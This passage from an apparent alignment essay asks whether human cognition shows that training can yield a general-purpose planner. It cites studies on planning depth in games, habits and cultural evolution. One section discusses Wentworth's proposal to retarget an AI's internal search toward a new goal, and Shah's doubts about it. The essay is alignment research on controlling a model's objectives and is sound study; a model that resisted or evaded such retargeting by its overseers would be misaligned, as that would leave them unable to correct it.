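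It is also unclear whether training should be compared with evolution. Zador describes two nested processes, evolution over generations and learning within a lifetime, and says that training an artificial network has to do the work of both. Learning within a lifetime changes the brain's connections directly, not through the genome. If people acquire much of their planning ability this way, the genomic bottleneck weakens the analogy less. But they learn with a brain that evolution has already prepared, whereas a network usually starts from random weights.

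### How far ahead people look

Planning ability is hard to measure in everyday life, so psychologists often study it in games. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues used four-in-a-row, the game on which Chen and colleagues later tested language models. Their model of a human player scores positions by simple features and searches through the most promising moves and replies. It discards moves that score badly and sometimes omits a feature. When fitted to each person's games, the model predicted 41% of that person's moves in positions not used for fitting. The squares in its search also tended to be the ones people looked at.

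Thirty people then played over five sessions. By the last, they were looking about one move further ahead, and their rating had risen by 90 points. An estimated 36 of these points came from deeper planning, 46 from fewer oversights and none from better judgement of positions. Among 1,000 users of a phone app, planning also deepened with practice, but their judgement of positions improved too.

The model's estimate of four to six moves is higher than what players report. Van Opheusden and colleagues caution that the later moves in a plan are vague, and that the model often keeps searching after its choice is settled. When they let the model stop earlier, the estimated depth fell, but experts still planned further ahead than novices.

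Chess gives more support to heuristics. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Gobet and Simon compared a top grandmaster's tournament games with matches in which he faced about six grandmasters at once. He had far less time to look ahead in those matches, but played only slightly worse. Much of his strength must therefore have come from recognising what a position called for. Gobet and Waters nevertheless accept, in their 2023 commentary *Searching for answers*, that the four-in-a-row players searched more deeply as they improved.

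Recognition and search may improve together. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that stronger players were better at reconstructing the features of a position that matter for play. They suggest that seeing these features quickly lets a player evaluate more positions in the same time. If so, learned heuristics speed up search instead of replacing it, which would fit Wentworth's account of general-purpose search.

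Experts have practised, but the argument for general-purpose search is about new problems. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied over 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all new to them. The games varied in board size and winning conditions. The model that best predicted first-time players' moves looks only one move ahead. It scores each move by how much it advances the player's goal and blocks the opponent's, and it evaluates about 500 times fewer positions than a model of expert play.

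People in this study read a few written rules and immediately began pursuing a new goal. This is good evidence that human problem-solving is retargetable, at least among similar games. But they searched very little, relying on heuristics that work for many goals because they take the goal as an input. The study's model of how people played was less accurate in games where getting three or four in a row meant losing, so its heuristics may not capture how people handle an unusual goal.

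Vendrov and Wentworth disagreed about whether to call this kind of thinking search. Vendrov called human thinking "not very search-like", estimating that a person solving a problem evaluates perhaps a few dozen possibilities, while A* or gradient descent typically evaluates millions on a realistic problem. Wentworth, whose definition of search requires no particular method, counted people's reliance on subproblems, abstractions and analogies as advanced search. Humans are a clear example of general-purpose search only under Wentworth's definition.

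### Changing a person's target

In the discussion of Wentworth's plan to retarget an AI's search, Shah asked whether the plan would work on an adult human if scientists could read and edit the brain in full detail. He expected that they still couldn't easily point the brain's search at a new target, because he thought human abilities were heavily tuned to particular domains. Wentworth thought they basically could, since people already accept quite arbitrary jobs and work out how to do them. He added that the result would be very unlike a normal human, because it would pursue its target single-mindedly.

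Wentworth also conceded that most people seldom use this ability and "mostly just operate out of cache", meaning from stored habits. Rebar, Vincent and colleagues provide some evidence for this in *How habitual is everyday life?* (2025). They asked 105 people six times a day for a week what they were doing and why. Habit had prompted 65% of the behaviours, and 76% matched what the person intended, so at least 41% were both habitual and intended. These figures rely on people's own reports and don't show where the habits came from. Someone might compare routes to a new office once and then follow the best one for years, so a search that people rarely run can still shape much of what they do.

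Jobs are weaker evidence about final targets. An employee who agrees to organise a conference may plan it very well but stop when the pay stops, because the employer has changed the problem she is working on without changing her reasons for working. To change her final target, someone editing her brain would have to replace the part that chooses what to work on, which is the difficulty Shah raised for AI systems. The human case therefore supports the fifth premise, that a search takes its target as a separable input, but mainly for subproblems. Nobody has tried the brain edit that would test the premise for final targets.

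A successful edit might also produce an inefficient planner. Xu, who made a similar point about Stockfish, observed that people could in theory devote themselves to building large iron cubes but are much better at seeking status.

### Knowledge that no individual worked out

Vendrov argued that humans could invent things like the steam engine because language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge and cooperate on a huge scale, not because individuals are especially good at search. Research on cultural evolution supports the first part of this argument. *Pathways to cultural adaptation* (2023) attributes much of our species' success to knowledge too plentiful or complex for one person to invent.

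Small improvements add up quickly when people copy them. If only one person in 1,000 ever improves a tool, a population of 10,000 makes ten improvements each generation and 500 in 50 generations. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* points out that even paper clips and dinner forks went through a series of poorer versions.

Some traditions work better than individual reasoning would. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it safe by lengthy soaking and toasting. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste can do serious harm over time, so a cook who judged the method by taste might drop a step that seemed pointless and slowly poison her family. She does better by following the custom, a heuristic whose purpose she may not know.

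*Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* summarises the opposing view, that humans succeed mainly by thinking and improvising. The two accounts are partly compatible, because somebody has to find the improvements that others copy. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (2026) finds that social learning takes hold only among agents of intermediate ability, because less capable agents provide too little worth copying and more capable ones have little need to copy. It also cites evidence that culture accumulates only once individuals are good enough at solving problems. So culture greatly reduces how much search each person needs to do, but probably doesn't eliminate it.

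Culture can itself be seen as a search by a whole population, which tries many variants and keeps the better ones. If so, the steam engine is evidence of what people achieve together, and using it as evidence about a single brain overestimates what that brain can do alone. A network trained on human writing also gets the results of this search without repeating it, which makes it easier to see how a language model could become very capable with only a modest search of its own.

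### One success among many species

The human example can't show how often selection produces planners. Only a species that can reason about its origins will ask how often this happens, so it will always find at least one example, itself, however rare such species are. Counting the species that never built computers doesn't give a fair estimate either, because most of them live in ways that may never have rewarded long-range planning.

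The timing of human evolution is similarly ambiguous evidence about how hard reasoning is to produce. Zador quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", resting on a billion years of sensory and motor skill. Modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, while vertebrates go back about 500 million years. Zador infers that reasoning may be fairly easy to produce once the older abilities are in place. But reasoning could also have needed an unusual combination of conditions. For instance, *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) traces human culture to the social life of hunter-gatherers, who moved often between camps and cooperated with people outside their families.

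Evolution combined a genomic bottleneck, learning within a lifetime, and eventually culture, so we can't tell from humans alone which of them mattered for planning. Researchers can separate them in artificial networks. For example, they could add Shuvaev and colleagues' bottleneck to agents learning Sokoban and check whether those agents develop a more general planner than agents trained without it.
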